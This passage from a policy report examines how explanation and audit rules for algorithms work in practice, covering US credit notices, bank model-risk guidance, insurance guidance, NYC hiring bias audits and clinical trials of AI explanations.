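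The second example has some basis in a real case. The circular cites a 2008 Federal Trade Commission complaint, which alleged that the lender CompuCredit limited customers' credit lines partly because they had shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. That allegation concerns how CompuCredit made its decisions, not what it wrote in its notices. The circular is evidence that the Bureau was worried about box-ticking, but it gives no figures on how often lenders tick the nearest box.

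In May 2025, under the second Trump administration, the Bureau withdrew both circulars along with 65 other guidance documents. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives three reasons. The Bureau now wants to issue guidance only when it is necessary and reduces the burden on firms. It is cutting back enforcement, so it has less need for guidance. And it thinks firms have no strong claim to keep documents that were generally non-binding. The notice says many of the Bureau's past interpretations were inconsistent with the law, but it doesn't single out either circular. It describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

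After the withdrawal, the Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give applicants specific and accurate reasons, and the warning against ticking the nearest box remains in the regulation's appendix. The withdrawal removed the guidance on applying these existing rules to AI, including the examples about professions and shopping and the warning about post-hoc explanations.

The Bureau then amended Regulation B itself, effective July 21, 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three areas of change, and adverse action notices aren't among them. The most important change for AI models is the end of the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the Bureau had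 already stopped using this test and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

This makes notices less useful for fighting discrimination. An odd reason on a notice might once have led someone to investigate whether that factor harmed one group more than others. Under the amended regulation, showing such harm is no longer enough to establish discrimination, and a list of four factors is unlikely to reveal what the lender intended.

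Weaker enforcement could matter even more. In its withdrawal notice, the Bureau said it planned to limit its own enforcement to what the law strictly requires, and noted that states and other federal agencies can also act. In Lambin and Raizonville's model, this would probably mean a lower chance of an audit by this regulator under the same rule. A lender must still send a notice, but it risks less if the notice is inaccurate, unless other enforcers fill the gap.

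### What Europe's top court asks for

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them by purely automated means. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a credit-scoring case. According to *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025), a company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedures and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because it isn't an explanation the person can understand.

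The court therefore asks for explanations that are both faithful and clear. This goes further than the American rule in one respect, because a US lender can name up to four factors without explaining how it used them. But the American rule also covers refusals by human loan officers, while the European right mainly covers decisions with no meaningful human involvement.

The two systems also treat credit bureaus differently. In an American sample letter, the lender tells the applicant that the bureau "played no part in our decision" and can't supply the reasons for it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the European court held that a credit score can itself count as a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The duty to explain can then fall on the company that produced the score, which should know much more about the model than a lender that only bought the score.

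A company may object that an explanation would reveal its trade secrets. Evans and colleagues report that the court suggested giving the disputed information to a court or regulator, which would decide what the person may see. This could help catch explanations that merely suit the company, because someone outside it would see more than the applicant does. But testing whether an explanation matches the model is different from deciding whether a secret deserves protection, and a judge would probably need expert help with that test. Evans and colleagues think many questions remain about how the procedure would work.

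### Formulaic notices that can still help

It is fair to call American notices formulaic. A lender can reduce a complicated decision to four short phrases, often from a list that Blattner and colleagues trace to historically common lending factors. The law leaves lenders free to choose their method, but the vocabulary can still become fixed, because a lender could replace its whole model and keep printing the same phrases. O'Shaughnessy cites analysts who argue that consumers can rarely act on the notices or use them easily.

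But even a crude notice can help an applicant find a mistake. If the lender used a credit report, applicants learn from the sample letters which bureau supplied it and that they can get a free copy and dispute errors. Someone who has never missed a payment and reads "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" knows to look for a late payment recorded by mistake. The phrase is enough if it points to the right part of the file, even if it doesn't describe how the model works. Konrad and colleagues cite these notices as evidence that people can contest decisions even when the system that made them is opaque.

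Notices are much better suited to correcting errors than to revealing discrimination, although Congress wanted them to do both. If a model uses an ordinary-looking input as a stand-in for race, the lender can name that input accurately and the applicant will see nothing wrong. An applicant also can't tell how the lender treated everyone else.

The rules might still discourage discrimination before a lender sends any notices. O'Shaughnessy quotes a lender's officer who argues that they force developers to ask of each input, "[a]re you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?" O'Shaughnessy also thinks the rules may lead lenders to favor more interpretable models. If so, they have increased work on understandable models, the opposite of what critics of explanation rules fear. But the officer has an obvious interest in presenting the industry's compliance as meaningful,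 and a lender could also avoid embarrassment by keeping the input and describing it more vaguely.

O'Shaughnessy adds that the rules may have created a market for tools designed to satisfy Regulation B. Competition among these tools won't necessarily produce faithful explanations. Refused applicants can't tell how good the tool behind their notice was, so they are unlikely to complain about a bad one. A lender that never tests its tool may not know how good it is either.

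## Bank supervision and the fixing of a standard toolkit

Bank supervision is a good place to test the claim that firms keep using approved methods after better ones exist. Supervisors can send in examiners to ask why a bank chose its explanation tool, while an applicant refused credit has no way to tell whether the tool is any good. American regulators also relied on the same guidance about models for fifteen years, long enough for habits to form, before replacing it in April 2026.

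### What SR 11-7 asked for

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued that guidance in April 2011. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces it to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks had relied on complex models that failed badly under extreme market stress, and too few independent people had questioned them.

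The main principle in the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is "effective challenge", meaning that objective, informed people analyze a model critically and get it changed if necessary. They need the right incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator lacks the right incentives if their bonus depends on launching the model, and lacks influence if nobody has to act on their findings.

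Regulators expected banks to validate a model in three ways. A bank should check that the design makes sense and that evidence supports it. It should monitor whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. It should compare the model's predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default and 4% do, this comparison will show that the model underestimated defaults.

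The guidance couldn't have told banks to use LIME or SHAP, which came out later, in 2016 and 2017. If it froze banks' choice of explanation methods, it did so indirectly, perhaps by saying that a model's design should be "generally supported by published research and sound industry practice". A bank can show such support more easily for a method its competitors already use than for one it is the first to try.

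In other passages, however, regulators told banks to compare alternative approaches and use a variety of tests, and said that new research might require them to replace their original methods. They also warned that a model's users may not question it if they think change is "expensive or difficult".

The bigger problem is that the best safeguard against outdated models, comparing predictions with outcomes, doesn't work for explanations. A bank will eventually notice an outdated credit model's bad predictions, but an explanation tool makes no predictions to check, so a bank could use an outdated one for years without seeing it fail. An examiner would then have to judge the bank's review of the tool in other ways. The guidance suggests looking at how extensive and clear the documentation is, what problems independent reviewers found and what managers did about them. Of these, documentation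 is the easiest to improve without learning anything about the model.

### How flexible guidance became rigid

SR 11-7 gradually became the common template for American banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank regulator, adopted it in 2017, and the OCC aligned its examiners' handbook with it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared the American guidance with later guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All of them cover governance, development, documentation, validation and monitoring. The other countries also built on international standards, so the overlap doesn't prove that they copied SR 11-7.

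The Federal Reserve told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that guidance letters like SR 11-7 are not binding. GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) concluded that SR 11-7 was nonetheless a rule that the Federal Reserve should have submitted to Congress, because it had "a substantial impact on the regulated community". This was a legal opinion about changes the guidance could cause, and GAO didn't measure how much banks had changed.

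*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by Orrick, a law firm that advises banks, reports that the guidance led to substantial spending on compliance, especially on regular validation, documentation and organizational structures. It adds that, according to industry feedback and recent OCC comments, the guidance was being applied more prescriptively than intended, especially at community banks. Davis Polk, another law firm that advises banks, writes that many people considered the guidance overly prescriptive but also unclear in key areas.

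Banks and their lawyers have an interest in lighter rules, but this complaint has some independent support. In 2011, regulators asked for a review of each model at least once a year, which could just confirm earlier validation work. They described full validation at "some fixed interval" as generally good practice. Yet OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 bulletin in which the OCC had to clarify that its guidance doesn't require community banks to validate their models every year. Some banks or examiners had apparently treated the annual review as a requirement for annual validation.

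The 2011 text also told banks to adapt the guidance to their size and their use of models. It said independence in validation was "not an end in itself" and that regulators should judge it by actions and outcomes. So practice became rigid even though the text was fairly flexible. This supports the general worry about approved methods, but the complaints are about schedules, paperwork and organization charts, and they don't show that any bank kept a worse explanation method because of SR 11-7.

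The spending Orrick describes is also relevant to the worry that documentation takes researchers away from understanding models. It can't show whether this happens, because validation can itself improve understanding, and nobody has shown what these employees would otherwise have done.

### Why regulators replaced it in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling. In its press release, the OCC (2026) also mentions its efforts to reduce "unnecessary burden".

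The agencies respond to prescriptive use by stating that the new guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for not following it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick, the previous threshold was $1 billion.

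Regulators now mention interpretability directly, but only as an option for banks that find it impractical to evaluate the theory behind a model. These banks can use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others, and the agencies don't say which measures to use. The OCC also withdrew its handbook, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say required banks to decide whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its purpose. Banks therefore have more freedom to choose an explanation method, whether because it is better or because it makes their model look good.

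The guidance covers ordinary machine-learning models, such as those that score loan applicants, but excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions. The agencies say they excluded both because the technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that they are changing too fast for any fixed framework. If the agencies agreed, they chose to have no framework for a while rather than one that would soon be out of date.

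That choice has a drawback too. The earlier American Banker piece points out that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge their generative systems. It also warns that an AI committee and a list of approved tools can make a bank look as if it has dealt with a risk when it hasn't. This is the concern about symbolic compliance again, and it can evidently arise without a detailed rule.

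Regulators published new templates within months. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Later in the year, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners that mainly covers generative and agentic AI. Its sixteen components range from data governance to documentation.

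The OCC calls its framework a "living document", expects to update it regularly and tells examiners to use their judgment. Regular updates could make a difference, since SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years. The call for judgment is less reassuring, because regulators also made one in 2011. A bank preparing for an examination could easily treat the sixteen components as a checklist.

### Where explanation tools fall short

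The paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues comes from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. It lists five limitations of explanation techniques. The examples here show how each could affect a lender.

| Limitation | Example |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation blames income, but the model relied on the applicant's postcode |
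| Instability | Two almost identical applicants get very different explanations |
| Failure to generalize | An explanation that fits existing customers is wrong for new ones |
| No ground truth | The lender has no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete |
| Misleading interpretations | A false explanation looks sensible to the examiner |

The lack of a ground truth for explanations could by itself keep an old method in place. A bank can justify a new credit model by showing that it predicts defaults better, but it has no equally simple way to show that another explanation method is better than SHAP. A cautious manager may therefore decide that replacing SHAP isn't worth having to defend the change.

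Under most guidelines, riskier models get more frequent and more intensive checks, and complexity counts as a risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the rules therefore, "somewhat ironically", make explainability more relevant for the models that lack it. It is sensible for supervisors to pay more attention to complex models used for important tasks, but this puts the most pressure on banks to produce explanations where their explanations are least reliable.

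Supervisors also differ on purchased models. The American guidance of 2011 let banks rely more on tests of how the output responds to changes in the input and on comparisons with other models. Japan accepts validation based on the best available information. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that doesn't fully understand a purchased model must treat it as unfit for use. This is formally the strictest approach, but it gives a bank that has already bought a model a strong reason to claim to understand it.

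Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest several changes to such guidelines:

- For critical decisions, banks could have to use models that are simple enough to understand directly, or else sufficiently informative explanation techniques.
- Since one technique may not be enough for a complex model, supervisors could require several, chosen for different audiences.
- Banks could set standards of explainability for each use, with higher standards where mistakes would do more harm.
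- Developers could have to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one by showing how much better it performs.
- Supervisors could let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the standard if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler models.

The last proposal would include safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic mechanisms that stop the model in extreme situations. It could reduce box-ticking by letting banks admit that they can't fully explain a model and accept closer monitoring instead. If banks had to either fully explain a model or abandon it, they would have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their explanations show.

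It could also keep banks from avoiding good models just because the usual tools can't explain them. The trade-press article *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reported this fear after American regulators asked banks about their use of machine learning. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. They would allow complex models only for some types of risk, or set a stricter minimum on the capital requirement. This caution seems right, since a bank saves money whenever such a model lowers that requirement.

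The paper recommends that guidelines "reflect industry practices and adapt as these evolve". This would keep them realistic, but it could also make common practices self-reinforcing, because regulators would base the guidelines on what most firms do and firms would then follow them.

### Shapley values and LIME in insurance guidance

The circle is easiest to imagine in insurance, where supervisors have named specific methods. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarize July 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. It says that insurers could deploy complex AI systems provided they also deploy tools "such as Shapley values or LIME", while recognizing the tools' limitations.

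An insurer can follow the guidance without using Shapley values or LIME. It could use only simple models, or use complex ones just to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. If the risks are high or the explanation tools are too limited, it could switch to a simpler alternative. If it can't explain a very complex system well enough, it should consider other protections, such as human oversight, and document them.

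Even so, an insurer's compliance staff will find a named method easier to defend than an unnamed one, which is a problem if the named method is poor. The insurance guidance suggests using LIME on complex systems. But when Blattner and colleagues tested lending models, LIME did hardly better than random choice at finding the inputs behind complex models' decisions. One study of credit data can't show that LIME fails in insurance too, but it is a good reason to test LIME before accepting it as a condition of deployment.

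The guidance also includes an example in which an insurer uses SHAP to tell a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. These precise-looking percentages depend on choices the customer can't see, such as which drivers the insurer compared the customer with. They also don't show whether each factor raised or lowered the premium.

### Why so many firms use SHAP

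The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, two British regulators, surveyed financial firms about AI in 2024. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the most widely used explanation methods were SHAP and feature importance, a family of methods that measure how much each input matters to a model. Firms might converge on such methods because regulators encourage them, because they are convenient, or because they work better than the alternatives.

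The insurance guidance that names SHAP can't explain the method's popularity in Britain, because it came out eight months after the survey. SR 11-7 is also an unlikely cause, since it predates SHAP. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an industry survey in which explainability was the top issue financial firms raised with regulators. Regulation therefore probably affects how much effort firms put into explaining their models, even if it has had little influence on which method they choose.

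There is better evidence for convenience. Anyone can download free software for the common methods. Many firms also use models they don't control, and half of the respondents to the British survey said they only partly understood their AI technology because it came from third parties. A firm can apply some versions of SHAP to such a model just by running it on different inputs, whereas a method that uses the model's internals would require the supplier's help. In the online study by Krishna and colleagues, some participants preferred LIME and SHAP simply because they were the usual choice for data in tables, even though no regulator had asked them to choose a method.

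Performance also explains part of the pattern. In tests by Blattner and colleagues, the better SHAP tools easily beat LIME on complex models, but some versions of SHAP did much worse than others. So a firm that chose SHAP for its results would have had to test the particular version on its own model. The British survey's ranking doesn't show how many firms did this.

The evidence can rule out some regulatory causes, and it shows that convenience and merit both influence firms' choices, but not how much each contributes. More importantly, a survey of popular methods in one year can't test the claim that the toolkit is freezing. If firms use SHAP because it is currently the best method, that becomes a problem only if a better one appears and they refuse to switch. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite several surveys and reviews in which firms used more than one technique, so the toolkit hasn't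 yet narrowed to a single method.

The change in American guidance offers a way to test this, because the guidance no longer covers most smaller banks but still covers the largest. Suppose that 10% of the banks in each group replaced their main explanation tool in the year before April 2026, and that 20% of the smaller banks and 12% of the larger ones did so in the year after. Switching would have risen by 8 percentage points more among the smaller banks, which would suggest that the old guidance had discouraged them from switching. If the rate stayed the same in both groups, convenience or merit would more likely explain why banks keep their tools.

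The comparison would be imperfect because regulators also relaxed their expectations for large banks, and many small banks now face the state examiners' new questions. Researchers would also need to ask banks why they switched tools and whether the new tool did better in tests. Still, the comparison would be much more informative than another list of popular methods.

### Whether to standardize mechanistic interpretability

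Mechanistic interpretability doesn't yet have a standard toolkit that regulation could freeze. Lan and colleagues think the lack of shared standards is itself a problem, because outsiders can't tell which findings to trust. Their main example is two peer-reviewed studies that reached conflicting conclusions about how a small network combines permutations.

One proposal is to build an online platform rather than write a finished set of rules. Researchers would use it to discuss studies continuously and to post replications, criticisms and failed experiments that would never become papers. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines that anyone could challenge with evidence and that professional auditors could draw on. Software would also track which claims depend on which assumptions, so that if an assumption failed, every claim that depended on it would come into doubt.

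They illustrate an audit with an invented study of a medical model that flags possible heart attacks. The study claims to have used activation patching to find the components responsible for the flags. The auditors check its data, rerun the experiment and get similar results. Then they notice that the study measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they instead use the difference between the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several components that had looked important have almost no effect or a negative one. The auditors conclude that hospitals can't use the study until someone repeats it with better measures.

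The example makes a good case for auditing, since ordinary replication would have missed the problem. It also shows how a sensible guideline could become a bad rule, because the difference in raw scores has its own weakness. In the Eiffel Tower example, it gave the most credit to a component that only made Rome less likely. A regulator who required this measure everywhere would replace one flaw with another. Lan and colleagues' general instructions for auditors include trying several measures, which is safer because a developer can't then get a good result just by choosing a favorable measure.

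They warn that passing a checklist can give a study "a false sense of rigor", and say that guidelines should cover only minimum requirements and stay open to revision so that the field doesn't lock in its assumptions too early. They add that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice.

Some critics think it is too early for standards. Lan and colleagues reply that this is a reason to start the discussion now, because the field may become too large and varied to organize later. Their argument is convincing for a discussion among researchers but much less so for a regulation. Suppose a regulator had adopted automated description scores for sparse autoencoders in 2024. A year later, Heap and colleagues found that these scores often failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones. Researchers could change their guidelines, but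 a regulator might need years to change a rule, and developers would keep submitting the scores in the meantime.

Other critics say methods change so fast that any standard will soon be useless. Lan and colleagues answer that general approaches such as activation patching will last, just as good programming habits have outlasted many software tools. They may be right, but they also describe mechanistic interpretability as an emerging field, and a rule can stay in force for fifteen years, as SR 11-7 did.

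Some of Lan and colleagues' guidelines would still make sense if a better tool replaced sparse autoencoders tomorrow, such as running a method on a random network, testing it on new data and checking its claims by intervening in the model. A rule based on such checks would let developers change tools, though someone would still have to decide what counts as passing. Lan and colleagues leave open who would govern the guidelines and how anyone would enforce them. They also acknowledge that exhaustive tests may take too much computing power on frontier models. Experts who work for AI developers would probably have a large say in both matters, and they could favor checks that their employers already pass.

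## Hiring and medicine: counts of compliance and trials with clinicians

Firms can end up helping to write the test they have to pass. This has happened in American employment law, and researchers have measured the extent.

### How an employer's procedures became proof of compliance

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work but doesn't tell employers which procedures to adopt. Over the following decades, employers set up equal-opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. These spread from company to company until they looked like a normal part of good management, although research has often found them ineffective. For example, a company might open a compliance office but give it no power to change anything.

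This is symbolic compliance, which the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied for much of her career. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) argue that it eventually changes the law. Employers adopt a procedure, their lawyers present it as a sign of good faith, and judges begin to infer from the procedure's existence alone that the employer didn't discriminate. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organizations that a law is supposed to control end up shaping what counts as obeying it.

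Her team studied a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students searched each opinion for 45 kinds of workplace procedure. They recorded "deference" whenever a judge treated a procedure as evidence of fairness without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes a case in which an appeals court faulted a dismissed hospital worker for not using the grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him it would be useless. In another case, a woman accused her supervisor of harassment, and her employer's policy required her to report it to that same supervisor. The court acknowledged this but still ruled for the employer, because "any reasonable policy will do".

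Deference appeared in 20–30% of opinions in the lower federal courts in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

Employees also did worse when judges deferred. Krieger and colleagues estimate that each procedure a judge deferred to cut an employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. That would reduce an even chance to about 25%, compared with about 23% if the judge had examined the procedure and found it adequate. An unexamined procedure therefore helped the employer nearly as much as one a judge had examined and approved.

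Written opinions don't show how a judge reached a decision, so some judges may have decided for the employer first and mentioned the procedure afterward. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge and was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees. But judges could also have deferred more often in cases that were weak for reasons the students didn't record.

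Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when employees lacked clout and when the law required them to rule on something nobody could observe, such as an employer's intent. A regulator judging an explanation of a model's decision is in a similar position, because nobody can directly observe the model's decision process either.

Some procedures were more than symbolic, though. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which concrete goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers, as long as someone held the organization accountable for meeting them. Diversity training and networking programs did little. These results suggest that targets are not always the problem.

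### New York's bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. The employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

A bias audit compares a tool's results for different groups, using a number called the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The ratio doesn't explain why the tool favored men, and it gives a rejected applicant even less useful information than a credit notice would.

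The law is still informative because it resembles a rule about explanations. Under both, a firm must produce a document about an algorithm that outsiders can't inspect, and the firm has a lot of control over what the document includes.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

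The other 253 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips tells employers that they can properly consider themselves outside the law if human managers play the predominant role.

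An employer that hasn't published an audit might also not use such a tool, not know about the law, be waiting for an auditor, or prefer to keep its audit private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether a missing document is a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to their letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Some of these employers may have had good reasons to stay silent. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with two impact ratios below 0.8 before the students started looking.

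Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that mark. Selective publication seems to explain part of this gap, but not all of it, because employers do publish some low ratios. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of 116 audits. The two results are compatible, since the first study's 13 different reports contained about 30 ratios each, and the nine low ones could have been spread over as many as nine reports.

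### Audits of invented applicants

Gerchick and colleagues found that about 16% of the audit reports used "test data" instead of records of real candidates, which the law allows when an employer has too few records. Some auditors produced the test data with a random number generator. Random scores will usually make a tool look fair to every group, whatever it does to real applicants. Interpretability researchers run a method on a random model to check whether its results mean anything, but these auditors reported the results from random data as the audit itself.

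Even audits of real applicants often had large gaps. In 83% of audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 Black applicants and half of the most successful group, for an impact ratio of 0.8. Another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2.

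Under such worst-case assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues admit that this test is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. An employer can also use an audit based on data pooled from other employers, so the results may include few or none of the employer's own decisions.

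Gerchick and colleagues think that only a small share of the problems came from breaking the rules. That makes these audits a good example of box-ticking, because an employer could comply fully with the law and still publish numbers with little connection to how its tool treated people.

### Weak enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit, published in December 2025, found enforcement "ineffective". The audit criticized the city's handling of complaints and said its reviews of companies were inaccurate.

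RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one. If all 17 were real, the city was catching about 6% of them. In the worked example of Lambin and Raizonville's model, an auditor that caught 40% of misconduct was weak enough to make the firm prefer obscurity. The comparison is rough, since a missing web page is different from a harmful algorithm and the 17 cases were only potential violations.

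The Comptroller's announcement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. An employer that published a poor audit was therefore easier to catch than one that published none. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has committed to most of the recommended changes and advises employers to expect stronger enforcement. DCI sells bias audits and so benefits if employers take that advice.

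A rule about explanations would probably be harder to enforce than this one. Anyone with the applicants' records can recalculate an impact ratio, but researchers still disagree about how to measure whether an explanation is faithful. If auditors can use random numbers to satisfy a rule that requires only simple division, they could satisfy a rule about faithfulness with meaningless evidence even more easily.

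The law changed hiring practices for at least one employer, which told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but kept them elsewhere. Whether applicants benefited depends on how biased the company's human recruiters are, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

### Whether explanations help doctors

The hiring studies count documents but don't test whether the documents help anyone. Medicine has better evidence on whether explanations help, because researchers can give them to some doctors and not others.

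*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to make doctors trust AI, show how it reaches decisions or reduce bias, though many people expect them to. For example, a heat map may highlight part of the lung on a chest X-ray. A doctor may assume that the model found signs of pneumonia there and feel reassured, but the model could have responded to something irrelevant in the same area, such as a scanner artifact.

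*Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published in *Science* the same year, warns against requiring post-hoc explanations of AI devices. Many of the devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed onto the market were black boxes, so any explanations it required of them would have to be post hoc.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) then tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, they recruited physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. They gave them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw two cases without AI and six with it, and the model's predictions were systematically biased in three of those six. The researchers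 randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed with AI.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model did a lot of damage, and explanations undid little of it. Their estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the true benefit could easily be zero. Explanations also seemed to help about as much with the ordinary model, which one wouldn't expect if they worked mainly by exposing bias.

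The study doesn't prove that explanations are useless against bias. Its results can't rule out a benefit of 7.2 points, which would undo almost two-thirds of the harm. The clinicians were also answering a survey about invented situations, not treating patients, and other kinds of explanation might work better. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. If so, even a perfectly faithful explanation could fail when clinicians don't understand it.

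### Other trials with clinicians

Later evidence is mixed, largely because the studies tested different things. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The added gain from the heat map wasn't statistically significant. The surgeons always saw the heat map last, so that gain would have included any benefit from looking at the scan again.

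The same review includes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated a common type of heat map as easy to understand and trustworthy. Those ratings measure how plausible an explanation seems, and they can be high even when the explanation does not improve accuracy. Only eight of the review's studies (15.7%) were rated as having a low risk of bias.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a clear benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Any explanation, faithful or not, that made people more willing to follow the advice would have raised their accuracy. Safety depends more on what happens when the advice is wrong, and *To explain or not to explain*, a 2022 review, cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognize.

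Giving doctors false explanations without telling them is a good way to test whether explanations inform them or only persuade them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this with an AI model that recommends insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the inputs and their stated contributions, and experts checked that the results didn't happen to make medical sense. If doctors gain as much confidence from shuffled explanations as from real ones, the content isn't what convinces them. The test covered only ten cases, but regulators could ask for a larger version before they accept an explanation as a safety feature.

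### Medical devices after approval

A regulator can also collect documents before a product goes on sale and learn little about it afterward. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* examined the FDA's documents for 692 AI devices approved from 1995 to 2023. The documents for only 62 devices (9.0%) contained a prospective study for monitoring the device after it went on sale. Konrad and colleagues cite this figure to argue for monitoring after release.

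The documents also contained little information about what happened before approval. Fewer than half gave detailed results of performance studies, and only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in those studies. The paperwork and the later monitoring were both weak, and a device could still be approved.

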